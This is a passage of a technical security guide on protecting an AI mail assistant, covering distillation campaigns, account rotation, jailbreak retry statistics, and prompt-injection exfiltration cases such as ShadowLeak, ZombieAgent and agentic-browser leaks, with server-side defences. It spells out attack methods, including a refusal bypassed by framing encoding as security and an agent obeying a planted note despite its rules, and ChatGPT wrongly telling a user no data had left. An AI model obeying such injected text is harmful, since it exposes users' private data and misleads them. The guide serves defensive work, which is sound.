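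Small-scale distillation is even harder to catch. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. One account asking 50 questions a day could collect 5,000 answers in 100 days. Any rate limit low enough to prevent that would also make the product useless to regular customers.

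### The replies and the US agencies' advisory

None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an April White House memo that also accused actors, mostly based in China, of using proxy accounts to evade detection.

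In July the White House accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 and threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026). Randy Xia of Moonshot replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 carried his reply in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, but does not present it as an official company statement. The dates make it implausible that Moonshot built all of K3 on Fable's answers, but it could still have used them in the last stage of training. Anthropic reported that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

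Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the claims against Moonshot. China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, calls this the Chinese government's first direct response to the Moonshot accusation.

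In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) widened the accusation to include Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the original three companies, and called distillation the core of their development strategy. They describe a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", premium subscriptions that companies buy in bulk and share among developers, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* adds that the campaigns automatically strip identifying metadata from requests.

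Some of the advisory's dates can't be right. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September. The commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

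Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic and the agencies agree on the methods used, which matter more than this dispute to somebody setting limits on a web service.

The law offers providers little help so far. Export controls restrict chips and some software, but Kevin Wolf, a former US export official, says querying a model through an API does not count as exporting it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, reports that a bill to cover remote access was still in committee in June. Providers' terms restrict the practice, but providers enforce them mainly by closing accounts, which resellers can replace.

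### Free chat products turned into unofficial APIs

Many people with far smaller aims also want to use a model more than one account allows. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, studied open-source projects that take the free access in a chat product or coding tool and offer it to other programs as an API. They found 513 such projects on GitHub, which drew on 64 services, and 93 percent of the projects were created in 2026.

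The researchers traced 1,588 inference paths, or routes through the code from an incoming request to a model and back. On 83.2 percent of them, the project sent its own HTTP or WebSocket requests to the service, copying those of the official page or app. CORS does not stop these requests because only browsers enforce it. Most of the other paths automated a browser, and a few controlled the official desktop or command-line program.

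The code selected or rotated accounts on 304 paths (19.1 percent). One project keeps a pool of accounts for Google's Antigravity and uses the first one that still has allowance for the requested model. When that allowance runs out, later requests go to the next account, so every account stays within its own limit. Another project, Aurora, uses the access ChatGPT gives to people who haven't logged in, so it needs no registered account.

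These figures describe what the code can do, not how much people use it. The median project had one star, GitHub's form of bookmark, and ten projects had 89 percent of all the stars. Account rotation also does nothing until a user supplies several accounts. But Hou and colleagues cite two reports from companies that see sign-ups. Stytch, which sells login software, described attackers who created thousands of accounts at the coding tool Kilo Code to claim free credits, then resold the accounts or the access. The payments company Stripe suspected multi-account abuse in 7.4 percent of customer sign-ups at AI companies.

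The services' terms have not prevented any of this. Of the 62 services whose terms the researchers could read, 58 explicitly prohibited at least one of the practices involved, such as automated access or account sharing. The paper still advises providers to write clearer rules on automated access, pooled allowances and resale. Clearer rules may help a provider justify closing an account, but they probably won't deter people who already ignore the terms.

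Their technical advice is more useful. They tell providers to check that a caller is entitled to free access at the endpoint that runs the model, to limit the reuse of login credentials, and to watch for several accounts using up their free allowances in a coordinated way. The study did not test these defences, though its findings give some idea of what each is up against:

- A check at the model endpoint covers all three kinds of path, whereas a check in the official page does nothing against a program that skips the page.
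- Limiting the reuse of credentials would affect the 298 paths on which projects import and keep cookies or access tokens. If the provider ties each login to one device or network, though, honest users have to log in again whenever they switch from office to phone.
- Checking that a request looks like it came from the official app is weak, because code on 287 paths already imitates the app's identifying details. Code on 195 paths also handles the challenges that servers send to spot automated programs.

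### The restaurant chatbot that wrote code

One of the services in the study is a customer support chatbot for the restaurant chain Chipotle. Hou and colleagues cite a report by the hosting company Vercel on Chipotlai Max, a project that turned the chatbot into a back end for coding tools. The tools used a model that Chipotle paid for to answer customers' questions.

Asking a chatbot meant for another purpose to write code isn't a jailbreak and is usually harmless, since many models write code for anyone who asks. A rate limit could cap the cost, but a patient programmer could stay within it, so someone has to decide what the chatbot is for and enforce that in code.

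The simplest way to discourage people from using a support chatbot as a substitute for a paid API is to set tight caps on the length of prompts and answers. A support answer rarely needs more than 300 tokens, and the conversation before it is short, while a coding tool sends long files and expects long answers. The server can enforce these caps without judging the subject of each question, but a customer who pastes in a long complaint would hit them too. The operator can also have a small model check whether each question concerns the business, though this adds some delay and wrongly refuses some customers.

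The mail assistant is harder to restrict by topic because people email each other about all kinds of subjects. A programmer may well ask it to explain an error report in an email. The team therefore accepts questions on any subject and relies on the spending limits to contain the cost.

### Trying a jailbreak many times

Models choose their words partly at random, so a jailbreak that fails once may work later. If one try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, then the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

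1 − (1 − p)^k

For a jailbreak that works once in a thousand tries, p = 0.1%, this gives:

| Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

With a limit of 50 requests a day per account, an attacker using one account needs 20 days to make 1,000 tries. Adding 19 more accounts cuts that to one day.

A limit on refused requests forces the attacker to use more accounts. Suppose the server permanently suspends an account after 20 refusals, whereas a daily quota would reset the next morning. Each account then gives the attacker only a 2 percent chance of success, and 1,000 tries take 50 accounts however long the attacker waits. The company also gets a warning, because ordinary users seldom get 20 refusals.

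The formula assumes that every try has the same p and that the tries are independent. Both assumptions can fail. If the operator has turned off the randomness in the model's output, repeating a refused prompt usually gives the same refusal. An attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal may improve with practice.

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues measured how the success rate grows with repeated tries, using models that are now old. They sent each harmful request in many slightly different versions and counted the requests for which at least one version succeeded. After 10,000 tries, the share was 89 percent for GPT-4o and 78 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If every try at every request had the same chance of success, a model that reached 89 percent after 10,000 tries would have reached only 2 percent after 100. The measured success rate rose much earlier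 and then flattened, roughly following a power law, in which each tenfold increase in tries brings a similar proportional improvement.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the flatter curve. The chance of continued failure on any one request can fall as the formula predicts, but requests differ so much in how likely they are to succeed that the average over all of them falls more slowly.

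An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that half of a set of harmful requests succeed once in 100 tries and the other half once in 100,000. The average chance on a single try is about 0.5%. The second column below uses that average in the formula, and the third treats the two halves separately:

| Tries per request | Predicted from the average | Actual share that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
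| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 82% |

A team that measured only single tries would expect almost everything to fail by the thousandth try, and would underrate its model's resistance to the harder half. It could also overrate the model's resistance to the easier half, where an attacker limited to 50 tries a day has a 39 percent chance of succeeding with a given request on the first day, although the average suggests 22 percent. The limit is of real use only against requests that need thousands of tries, so the team should test each kind of harmful request separately, with many tries each, and improve the model's refusals where attacks succeed early.

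### One harmful answer to one permitted request

Rate limits can slow down distillation, which needs thousands of answers because each is of little use by itself. They can't prevent misuse that needs only one answer, such as getting instructions for making a weapon, because they have to permit at least one request. A jailbreak that someone else has already published may work on the first try.

Only a content check can block a harmful answer before the user sees it. A classifier, here a smaller model trained to recognise forbidden material, can check the question before the main model runs and the answer before releasing it. Checking the answer delays streaming, but it matters because a disguised question can look harmless.

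Some harmful answers contain nothing for a classifier to detect. For example, a user might ask the mail assistant for a polite email, in the landlord's style, telling a tenant about a new bank account for the rent. A letting agent and a fraudster might both need the same text. The assistant can refuse to send the email from anyone else's address, but the user can copy the text and send it another way.

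Classifiers also flag honest users' questions, and when harmful questions are rare, even a low error rate can make most flags false. The assistant's daily budget pays for about 45,000 ordinary questions. Suppose 10 of them are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest (all invented rates). It would then raise about 9 correct alarms and 225 false ones, so about 24 of every 25 flagged questions would be innocent.

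The formula for repeated jailbreaks also gives the chance that an honest user will trigger a false alarm. With a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, someone who asks 20 questions a day, or 600 a month, has a 95 percent chance of triggering at least one each month. A service that suspended people after a single alarm would eventually suspend nearly all its regular users. After one alarm, a proportionate response is to block the answer and explain why. The service should suspend a user only after several alarms.

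### What the additions cost honest users

The remaining additions all make it harder for one person to pose as many users. They differ in whom they exclude and what the company must know to use them.

Requiring payment makes each account cost money, and a shared card can link accounts, as it did in DeepSeek's case. This deters people who want free computing far more than it deters a company with a training budget. The US agencies accuse Chinese developers of buying premium subscriptions in bulk. A subscription with generous limits can be cheaper than paying by the token, so the agencies advise providers to compare what each subscriber uses with what the subscription costs. Requiring payment also excludes people without a bank card and makes everyone else's questions traceable to a name.

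A company can go further by checking identity, asking for a phone number or a government document and limiting each to one account. Documents are the hardest to get in bulk, although people can lend or sell them. Collecting them also leaves the company with a store of documents worth stealing, and someone asking about an illness or an employer may reasonably not want to show a passport first. In February, Anthropic took the narrower measure of strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

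Account linking requires no action from the user. The server compares network addresses, payment methods, timing and the structure of prompts, and treats accounts that match as one. It is the best defence against the campaigns above, since they stood out only when Anthropic looked at many accounts together. But it requires keeping detailed records of what people do. Thousands of honest users in an office or university can also share one network address, and students who all send the same course exercise to the model can look like a coordinated campaign.

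| Addition | Misuse it makes harder | What still gets through | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Repeated free trials, resale of free access | Well-funded distillation, stolen cards | No access without a card; less anonymity |
| Identity checks | Large numbers of accounts | Borrowed or bought identities | Private documents at risk; some people can't or won't supply them |
| Linking accounts | Coordinated use of many accounts | Small campaigns, accounts that share no clues | Monitoring; people on a shared network may look like one user |
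| Limit on refusals | Repeated jailbreak attempts | Jailbreaks that work early | Suspensions for people whose work involves sensitive subjects |
| Content classifiers | A single harmful answer | Harmful uses of harmless text | False alarms, delay, and perhaps a reviewer reading private mail |

Anthropic's post describes its verification and detection but does not give the number of honest customers they have turned away. A team that adds such checks should track how often they block honest users, for example by recording how many suspended users appeal and how many of those it reinstates.

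The mail assistant's team first cuts the free trial from $5 a day for two weeks to $5 in total per account, enough for about 45 ordinary questions. An honest visitor can still test the product hard for an afternoon, but a reseller now gets $5 from each account instead of $70. Paying customers need a card. Employees of a customer organisation need neither a card nor a document, because their employer controls who gets an account and pays for what they use.

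The server links trial accounts only if at least two clues connect them, such as a shared payment method and creation in the same burst of sign-ups over a few minutes. Linked accounts share one trial allowance and keep working until it runs out. If the server links two strangers' accounts by mistake, they lose part of a free trial, which is easier to put right than a ban.

The server counts the model's refusals for each account, and the count does not reset overnight. After 20 refusals, it pauses the account's use of the model and asks a person to review the account. A toxicologist whose ordinary questions trigger a refusal a third of the time would reach that limit after 60 questions, so the reviewer can exempt an account. The reviewer sees the refused questions but not the related mail, unless the user agrees. This makes some cases harder to judge, but it keeps staff from reading customers'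 mail because of a classifier's mistake.

The US agencies also advise providers to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the answers are less useful for training. The team rejects this measure because a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it, and could not appeal. The same advisory describes distillers who test the quality of answers to detect such changes, so they may be more likely to notice than a tenant who relies on a summary of the lease. The assistant instead tells users when it limits their accounts.

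## Prompt injection that the three controls do not stop

Account limits do little against a hostile email, because the attack works through an honest user's account. Suppose the mail assistant has all three controls set up correctly. The CSP permits images only from the app's own origin, CORS permits only the app's page, and each question has a budget. An attacker then sends a user an email with "rent" in the subject line and, below some ordinary text, instructions for the assistant.

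### Where the instruction gets in

The email arrives through the mail system, where none of the three controls operates. The next morning the user asks what their landlord has written about the rent. The controls correctly allow the question because the API's address is in the Content Security Policy, the CORS preflight succeeds, and the user is far below every rate limit.

The server then searches the mailbox and finds the attacker's email among the results. Ordinary code adds the email's text to the prompt. No browser is involved, so CSP and CORS don't apply, and the rate limiter only counts a few hundred more tokens. The model processes the attacker's instruction before it generates its next word. The controls can still limit what happens next, for example by blocking an image in the answer or ending a long loop.

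Services put markers around each part of a prompt to show whether it came from the operator, the user or a tool, and developers train models to treat a tool's results as information, not orders. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models instead judge where text came from largely by how it sounds. They trained small classifiers on a model's internal activity while it read the same web text inside each kind of marker, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then took passages in the style of the model's own reasoning and marked them as the user's words. On average, the classifiers gave an 85 percent probability that the passages were the model's reasoning and a 2 percent probability that they were the user's words.

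This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2 percent where the classifiers measured the least confusion to 70 percent where they measured the most. An agent can therefore give an email some of the user's authority because it sounds like the user, regardless of how the email is labelled.

### Data that leaves from the server

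Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that leaked data from OpenAI's servers rather than the victim's browser. It targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that reads websites and connected accounts, then writes a report. Radware, a security company, sent an email that looked like a message about a staff restructuring. The email instructed the agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and open a URL containing them. When the user asked for research on the day's emails, OpenAI's server opened the URL. Because the request came from OpenAI's cloud, a CSP could not block it and the employer's network monitoring could not inspect it.

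The agent refused the first, blunter versions of the email. Later it opened the attacker's address but left out the personal data. The researchers got past this by presenting an encoding step as a security measure. The model encoded the data first, so the software that ran the request received only a meaningless string.

Radware reports that the final version of the email worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes what appears to be the same email and says it worked half the time with the same request from the user. Radware had several variants of the email, which may explain the difference. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after the report.

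OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, so it would open a link only exactly as received. The mail assistant has a similar rule for links in its answers. Radware's *ZombieAgent* got round ChatGPT's rule with an email that contained a ready-made address for each letter and digit. The model opened them in the order that spelled out the stolen text. OpenAI fixed this on 16 December 2025, nearly three months after the first report.

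With this method, an agent that makes k requests, each to one of n addresses in the email, can send the attacker any one of n^k messages. A six-digit login code has a million possible values, so sending it takes six requests with ten addresses, or two with a thousand. Capping the number of fetches would slow the theft of a long letter but not of a login code.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests that an agent should not visit the same address twice in a session, which makes repeated letters harder to send. But Radware also built a set of addresses numbered by position to keep the letters in order. With such a set, the attacker never needs to reuse an address, although the email has to be longer.

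Data can also leak through tools that run code. ChatGPT can write Python and run it in an isolated container, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The container could not connect to websites, but it could look up domain names. Data placed in a name can reach the domain's owner through the lookup, as with OpenClaw's link icons. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) used this to send out a patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment. Replies to the lookups could carry commands back, which gave the researchers remote control of the container.

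ChatGPT normally shows a request for approval before it sends data to an outside service, but none appeared here. Check Point Research explains that the model did not treat the lookups as a transfer because it operated on the assumption that the container could not send anything out. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT's answer was no. The attack began with a prompt the victim pasted in or with a custom GPT, not with an email. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished the fix on 20 February 2026. The mail assistant's team will have to block domain lookups as well as connections if it adds a tool that runs code.

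### Answers that deceive the user

An attacker who can't get data out may instead insert text into the assistant's answer. In *ChatGPhish*, the security company Permiso added instructions to the end of a web page and used a menu in Firefox to ask ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a proper summary, followed by a notice that a new device had joined the user's account and a link to the attacker's site. Another version of the notice included a QR code. Scanning it opens the site on the user's phone, which bypasses the desktop browser's warnings.

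The mail assistant's CSP would have blocked the QR code, because the image came from the attacker's storage on Amazon. It would also have blocked a tracking image that let the attacker see when the victim read the summary. It would not have removed the false notice. If the notice came by email, the link would have stayed too, because the team's link rule allows URLs that appear in the user's mail.

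Permiso points out that ChatGPT's links carried no label showing their source. The mail assistant can add one, because its server can match each link to the message it came from and the page can print the sender's address beside it. The label should appear in the assistant's own part of the interface, outside the text that the model writes. A user who reads that a security notice came from a stranger's email has a fair chance of noticing the fraud. OpenAI first marked Permiso's report as not reproducible, then closed a revised version as a duplicate of an earlier one.

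A label helps less when a false answer contains no link. If the attacker's email claims that the landlord has changed banks, the assistant may repeat the claim. The page can show the sentence from the original message beside any bank details in the answer, which at least directs the user to the source. If the product remembers things between conversations, the harm can also continue beyond one answer. In *ZombieAgent*, a shared file altered the medical history in ChatGPT's memory, and the user later received misleading medical advice based on it.

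### Actions within the assistant's permissions

The assistant can also do damage with a tool it is authorised to use. The security company Reco tested Claude Fable 5 as a sales agent on Salesforce's Agentforce. The operator had told the model to treat the contents of customer records as data and to flag any instructions in them. Reco planted a note in one record, disguised as an internal routing notice. The model followed the note and looked up an unrelated company's deals before drafting the email the user had asked for.

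That query was a legitimate operation for a sales agent, so an access check had no grounds to block it. The model's stated reason, to avoid interfering with an existing deal, was also plausible. The same failure would be much worse in an agent that can send mail. An injected instruction to forward last month's messages needs no web address, since the mail system carries the data to the attacker. The API would record one question from a logged-in user and one email sent.

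### Agents that operate a browser

The same-origin policy separates scripts on one site from data on another. It doesn't restrict the person using the browser, who can read a bank statement in one tab and type its contents into a form in another. An agent that operates the browser has the same access. It can read pages from any origin and act on other sites with the user's logins, so instructions on a hostile page can lead it to carry data from one site to another.

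Roesner and Kohlbrenner, in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven such products in early 2026. In their attack, a hostile page embeds a sensitive page in a frame. When the user asks the agent to summarise the screen, hidden text on the hostile page directs it to include the framed page in its summary and type the summary into a form that submits automatically. No script reads across origins. The attack worked in full on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the conditions for it, provided an injection succeeded.

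The mail assistant's page can't be loaded in other sites' frames, so this version would fail against it, but an agent with access to other tabs doesn't need a frame. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a test by the security company LayerX on six AI browsers and plugins. A web page gave the agent a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers, which led the agent to treat the situation as a game. The game then redirected it to the victim's private code repository, where it copied login credentials for the attacker. All six agents complied. According to LayerX, OpenAI fixed the problem in Atlas, Anthropic's attempted fix failed, and Perplexity closed the report without acting.

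A website's operator can do little about this. When an agent clicks a button on the mail page, the request has the user's cookie and the correct Origin header, so it passes every check from the section on CORS. The API can require the password again before a dangerous change, such as forwarding all mail to a new address, but all other protection depends on the browser.

Google gives Chrome's agent its own same-origin policy. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins that the browser keeps for each task. The agent may read pages only from origins on either list, and may click and type only on origins on the second. The browser doesn't show the model frames from any other origin. To add an origin, the agent needs approval from a separate component that never reads web content, so a hostile page can't give it instructions directly.

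A second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's request. It receives a description of the action but not the text of the page. Chrome also restricts addresses written by the model to ones that are already publicly known, which should stop most attempts to put private data in an address. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password, and the agent is supposed to ask before it buys something or sends a message.

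The first version that Google released had only one of these lists, the origins on which the agent may act. That may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner, testing a month or two later, still found the conditions for their attack in Chrome. The lists also can't help when the attacker's text is on a site the agent is allowed to use. For example, a hostile email is on the mail site's origin, which has to be on the second list for the agent to answer mail.

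### How often models resist

Developers have made models much harder to inject. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer. About 3 percent of the attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least some of the time, and success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked across 21 of the scenarios and several families of models.

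Those models are now old. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026. No attack on it succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5 percent of the time against Opus 4.8. Gray Swan also runs a recurring public competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants try to make agents leak data, destroy it or spend money.

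No successes in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it doesn't establish a rate of zero. If the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, a true success rate of 2.3 percent would still produce no successes one time in 20. Real attackers also don't choose attacks at random, because they keep whatever works and discard the rest.

Ye and colleagues asked agents to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. When the command was simply faked to look like the user's, it succeeded at most 2 percent of the time on every model but one. Adding invented reasoning in the model's own style raised success to between 56 and 70 percent. These were models from 2025, and newer ones may well resist this attack, but the result suggests that the low success rate of the plain command came from models recognising familiar attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the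 same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents trained on more attacks became easier to hijack. A large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over.

Filters around the model have similar limits. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) used an automated attacker that learned from each failure to try to extract three secrets from a chatbot's instructions, with ten attempts per round. A filter on incoming text, which combined fixed patterns with a classifier, failed after 39 rounds. Telling the model to rank the operator's instructions above the user's failed after 247 rounds. A fixed rule in ordinary code, which blocked any answer containing text from the instructions, let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts.

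The researchers conclude that application code, not the model, should enforce security. Most of them work for a company that sells this kind of testing, and the experiment favours their conclusion because the output rule and the program that scored leaks both looked for exact strings. If the model had spelled out a secret with hyphens between the letters, both would have missed it. ShadowLeak extracted data in a similarly altered form. With every defence on except the output rule, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something but none leaked a secret, which is evidence against the researchers' conclusion.

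### Why a good filter is not a rule

If an injected email works on 2 percent of the mailboxes it reaches, an attacker who sends it to 10,000 of the assistant's users can expect to get into 200 mailboxes and loses almost nothing from the 9,800 failures. The attacker can then reword the email and try those 9,800 again, just as a user can reword a failed jailbreak and retry it.

The browser enforces the directive img-src 'self' deterministically. It compares each image's address with the list of allowed sources, and nothing in the email can influence that comparison, so rewording the email cannot make the browser load an image from the attacker's server.

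Rules can fail, as EchoLeak and SearchLeak showed, but each failure could be traced to a specific permitted domain. Once the company removes that domain, the attack stops working for everyone. After a company retrains a model, attacks succeed less often, but the company still doesn't know which email will work next.

OpenAI also says that products that screen incoming text for injections usually miss fully developed attacks, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. For example, an email about restructuring that asks for an employee's address could be genuine.

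### Defences on the mail assistant's server

Willison calls the combination that makes these leaks possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the theft. The mail assistant can't avoid the first two, because a mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers, so the remaining option is to remove its way to send data out.

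The team therefore has ordinary code decide on every tool call that the model requests:

```
def permitted(call, task):
    if call.tool in ("search_mail", "read_mail",
                     "label_mail"):
        return True
    if call.tool == "fetch":
        return call.url in task.urls_from_user
    return False
```

The server fills `urls_from_user` from the user's question before it searches any mail. An address in an email is not on that list, so the ready-made addresses in ZombieAgent would be useless. The code that fetches pages also rejects private addresses and checks each redirect. Only this code can reach the open web. The team also enforces that restriction in the firewall, in case someone later adds a tool and forgets to use this code. The server's connection to the model provider has to stay open, but the model can't choose where that connection goes.

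The drawback is that users can't ask the assistant to open a link from their landlord and explain what is there. To allow this, the page can offer to add one address at a time, showing it in full. An attacker could still learn a little from which of many addresses the user approves, but stealing a login code this way would require the user to click several links from a stranger.

The model also gets fewer permissions. The access token behind its tools can read and label messages but can't send, delete or forward them. The assistant writes drafts, and only the Send button on the page can send one. Mail searches filter out messages that contain login codes, which the assistant rarely needs, though the filter will miss some.

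A service can keep private data and hostile text apart within a single task by having one model read the message and another act. Suppose the team wants to put the rent's due date in the user's calendar. A model with no tools reads the landlord's letter and returns a date and an amount. Ordinary code checks that they are a date and a number, then passes them to the part that can write to the calendar. A hostile letter could still supply a wrong date, but it couldn't do anything else. The method fails if the first model returns free text, because a summary can contain the attacker's instruction. Summaries should go to the user, not to a model with tools. Parker says this two-model pattern partly inspired Chrome's critic.

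Confirmation comes last because users stop paying attention to prompts they see too often. ChatGPT's Safe Url check looks for cases where information from the conversation would reach a third party. It either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent try something else. Such a prompt works well when it is rare and the user can read what it shows. If the data had been through ShadowLeak's encoding step, most people could not read the string displayed in the prompt. Check Point's lookups never triggered a prompt because nobody had classed them as sending data. The mail assistant asks for confirmation by showing the draft itself, with the recipient and the whole text. The page takes both from the data it will send, not from the model's description of it.

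Radware recommends two more measures. One is to strip invisible text from emails before the model reads them. This takes little effort and means the user can see all the text the model reads, but the restructuring email would have worked even if all its text had been visible. The other is to monitor whether an agent's actions still fit the user's request. Radware has a product for this, but the monitor is another filter that will sometimes be wrong.

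### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers ChatGPT users a version of this trade-off called Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for companies, schools and hospitals, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. Lockdown Mode removes the features through which data could leave, whatever the model has read, rather than trying to recognise injections.

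| Feature | In Lockdown Mode | Kind of leak it closes |
|---|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only | Web addresses that carry data, as in ZombieAgent |
| Images in answers | Often missing; none from the web | Image addresses that carry data |
| Deep Research | Off | ShadowLeak |
| Agent mode | Off | Data typed into other websites |
| Apps written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access, even with the user's approval | Apps that contact an attacker's server |
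| Downloading files for analysis | Off; users can still upload files | Download addresses that carry data |
| Connected services, on personal accounts | No live access or changes where these conflict with the protections | Data sent through another company's service |

The drawback is clearest in browsing. OpenAI's servers answer from stored copies, so no request leaves the company's network while the user is asking, but the results may be out of date or missing. Someone checking today's train times would have to switch the mode off. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* says users can do this for a single chat, which is practical but relies on them to remember which chats contain sensitive material.

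The help page lists several limits of the setting. An injection in an uploaded file or a stored web page can still make an answer wrong. Memory stays on, so a false entry like the one in ZombieAgent could keep affecting answers. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company workspaces it doesn't switch off every connected app, and administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them to avoid any action that writes data where an outsider might see it, even in an app they trust.

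The table also has no entry for domain lookups from the code container, so closing that route seems to have depended on the separate fix in February. The popup flaw in ChatGPT's preview, described earlier, bypassed the mode. A rule of this kind covers only the routes its designers have listed. Willison (2026) was still right to welcome the mode, because a persuasive email cannot reopen a route that OpenAI has closed.

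### Better models or tighter limits

A good deal of evidence supports relying on better models. OpenAI says that most of the attacks it knows of fail because training makes the agent refuse, and it expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a person would. Attack success rates have fallen from one generation of models to the next. Tight limits on what an agent can do also remove the features people want most, and users may leave a product that can't open links for one that can. There is hardly any alternative to better models for preventing false answers. No rule in the server's code can determine whether a landlord has really changed banks, but a capable model might detect that the new details came from an unfamiliar address.

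The evidence favours limits as a defence against theft and irreversible actions, because the attacker chooses the email and can try thousands of times, and one leaked mailbox can't be recalled. Ye and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that training on known attacks will protect against new ones, at least until models keep better track of who wrote what. OpenAI doesn't rely on its models alone. It recommends building in the limits a human employee would have in the same job, such as a cap on the refunds a support agent can give.

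The mail assistant's team lets the model act without asking only where a mistake would do little harm. The model may label messages, because a user can remove a wrong label in a second, but it may not send mail. Automatic sending would save a user one click per reply, but with 10,000 users, an injection that worked on even one mailbox in a thousand would expose ten people's mail.

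## Testing the controls

All three controls can fail without any visible sign. If a developer leaves out a semicolon between two directives in a policy, the browser reads the second as extra values of the first. The page still works, but the browser doesn't enforce the second directive. PortSwigger's *Using form hijacking to bypass CSP* lists missing semicolons and unquoted nonces among the common errors in a scan of real sites. Rereading the configuration is a poor way to catch such errors, so the mail assistant's team tests what the browser and the server actually do.

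The tests run on a copy of the service with invented mail, separate accounts and a separate API key. For most tests, the team replaces the model with a stub, a small program that accepts the same requests and streams back text the tester has chosen.

### From report-only to enforcement

To use report-only mode, which blocks nothing, the server sends two headers:

```
Reporting-Endpoints: csp="https://app.assistant.example/csp-reports"
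Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only: default-src 'none';
  img-src 'self'; ...; report-to csp
```

The first header names the collector's address, and report-to refers to that name. Without report-to, the browser sends no reports. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header* says that report-only mode doesn't work from a meta tag and ignores the sandbox directive. The team can therefore test the preview frame's sandbox only by enforcing it. All major browsers have supported these reports since Firefox 149 came out on 24 March 2026, according to Web Platform DX's *CSP violation reports*. For older browsers, the policy can also include report-uri, the directive that report-to replaces.

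A report is a short piece of JSON. MDN's *Content-Security-Policy* lists all its fields, of which these matter most:

```
{
  "type": "csp-violation",
  "body": {
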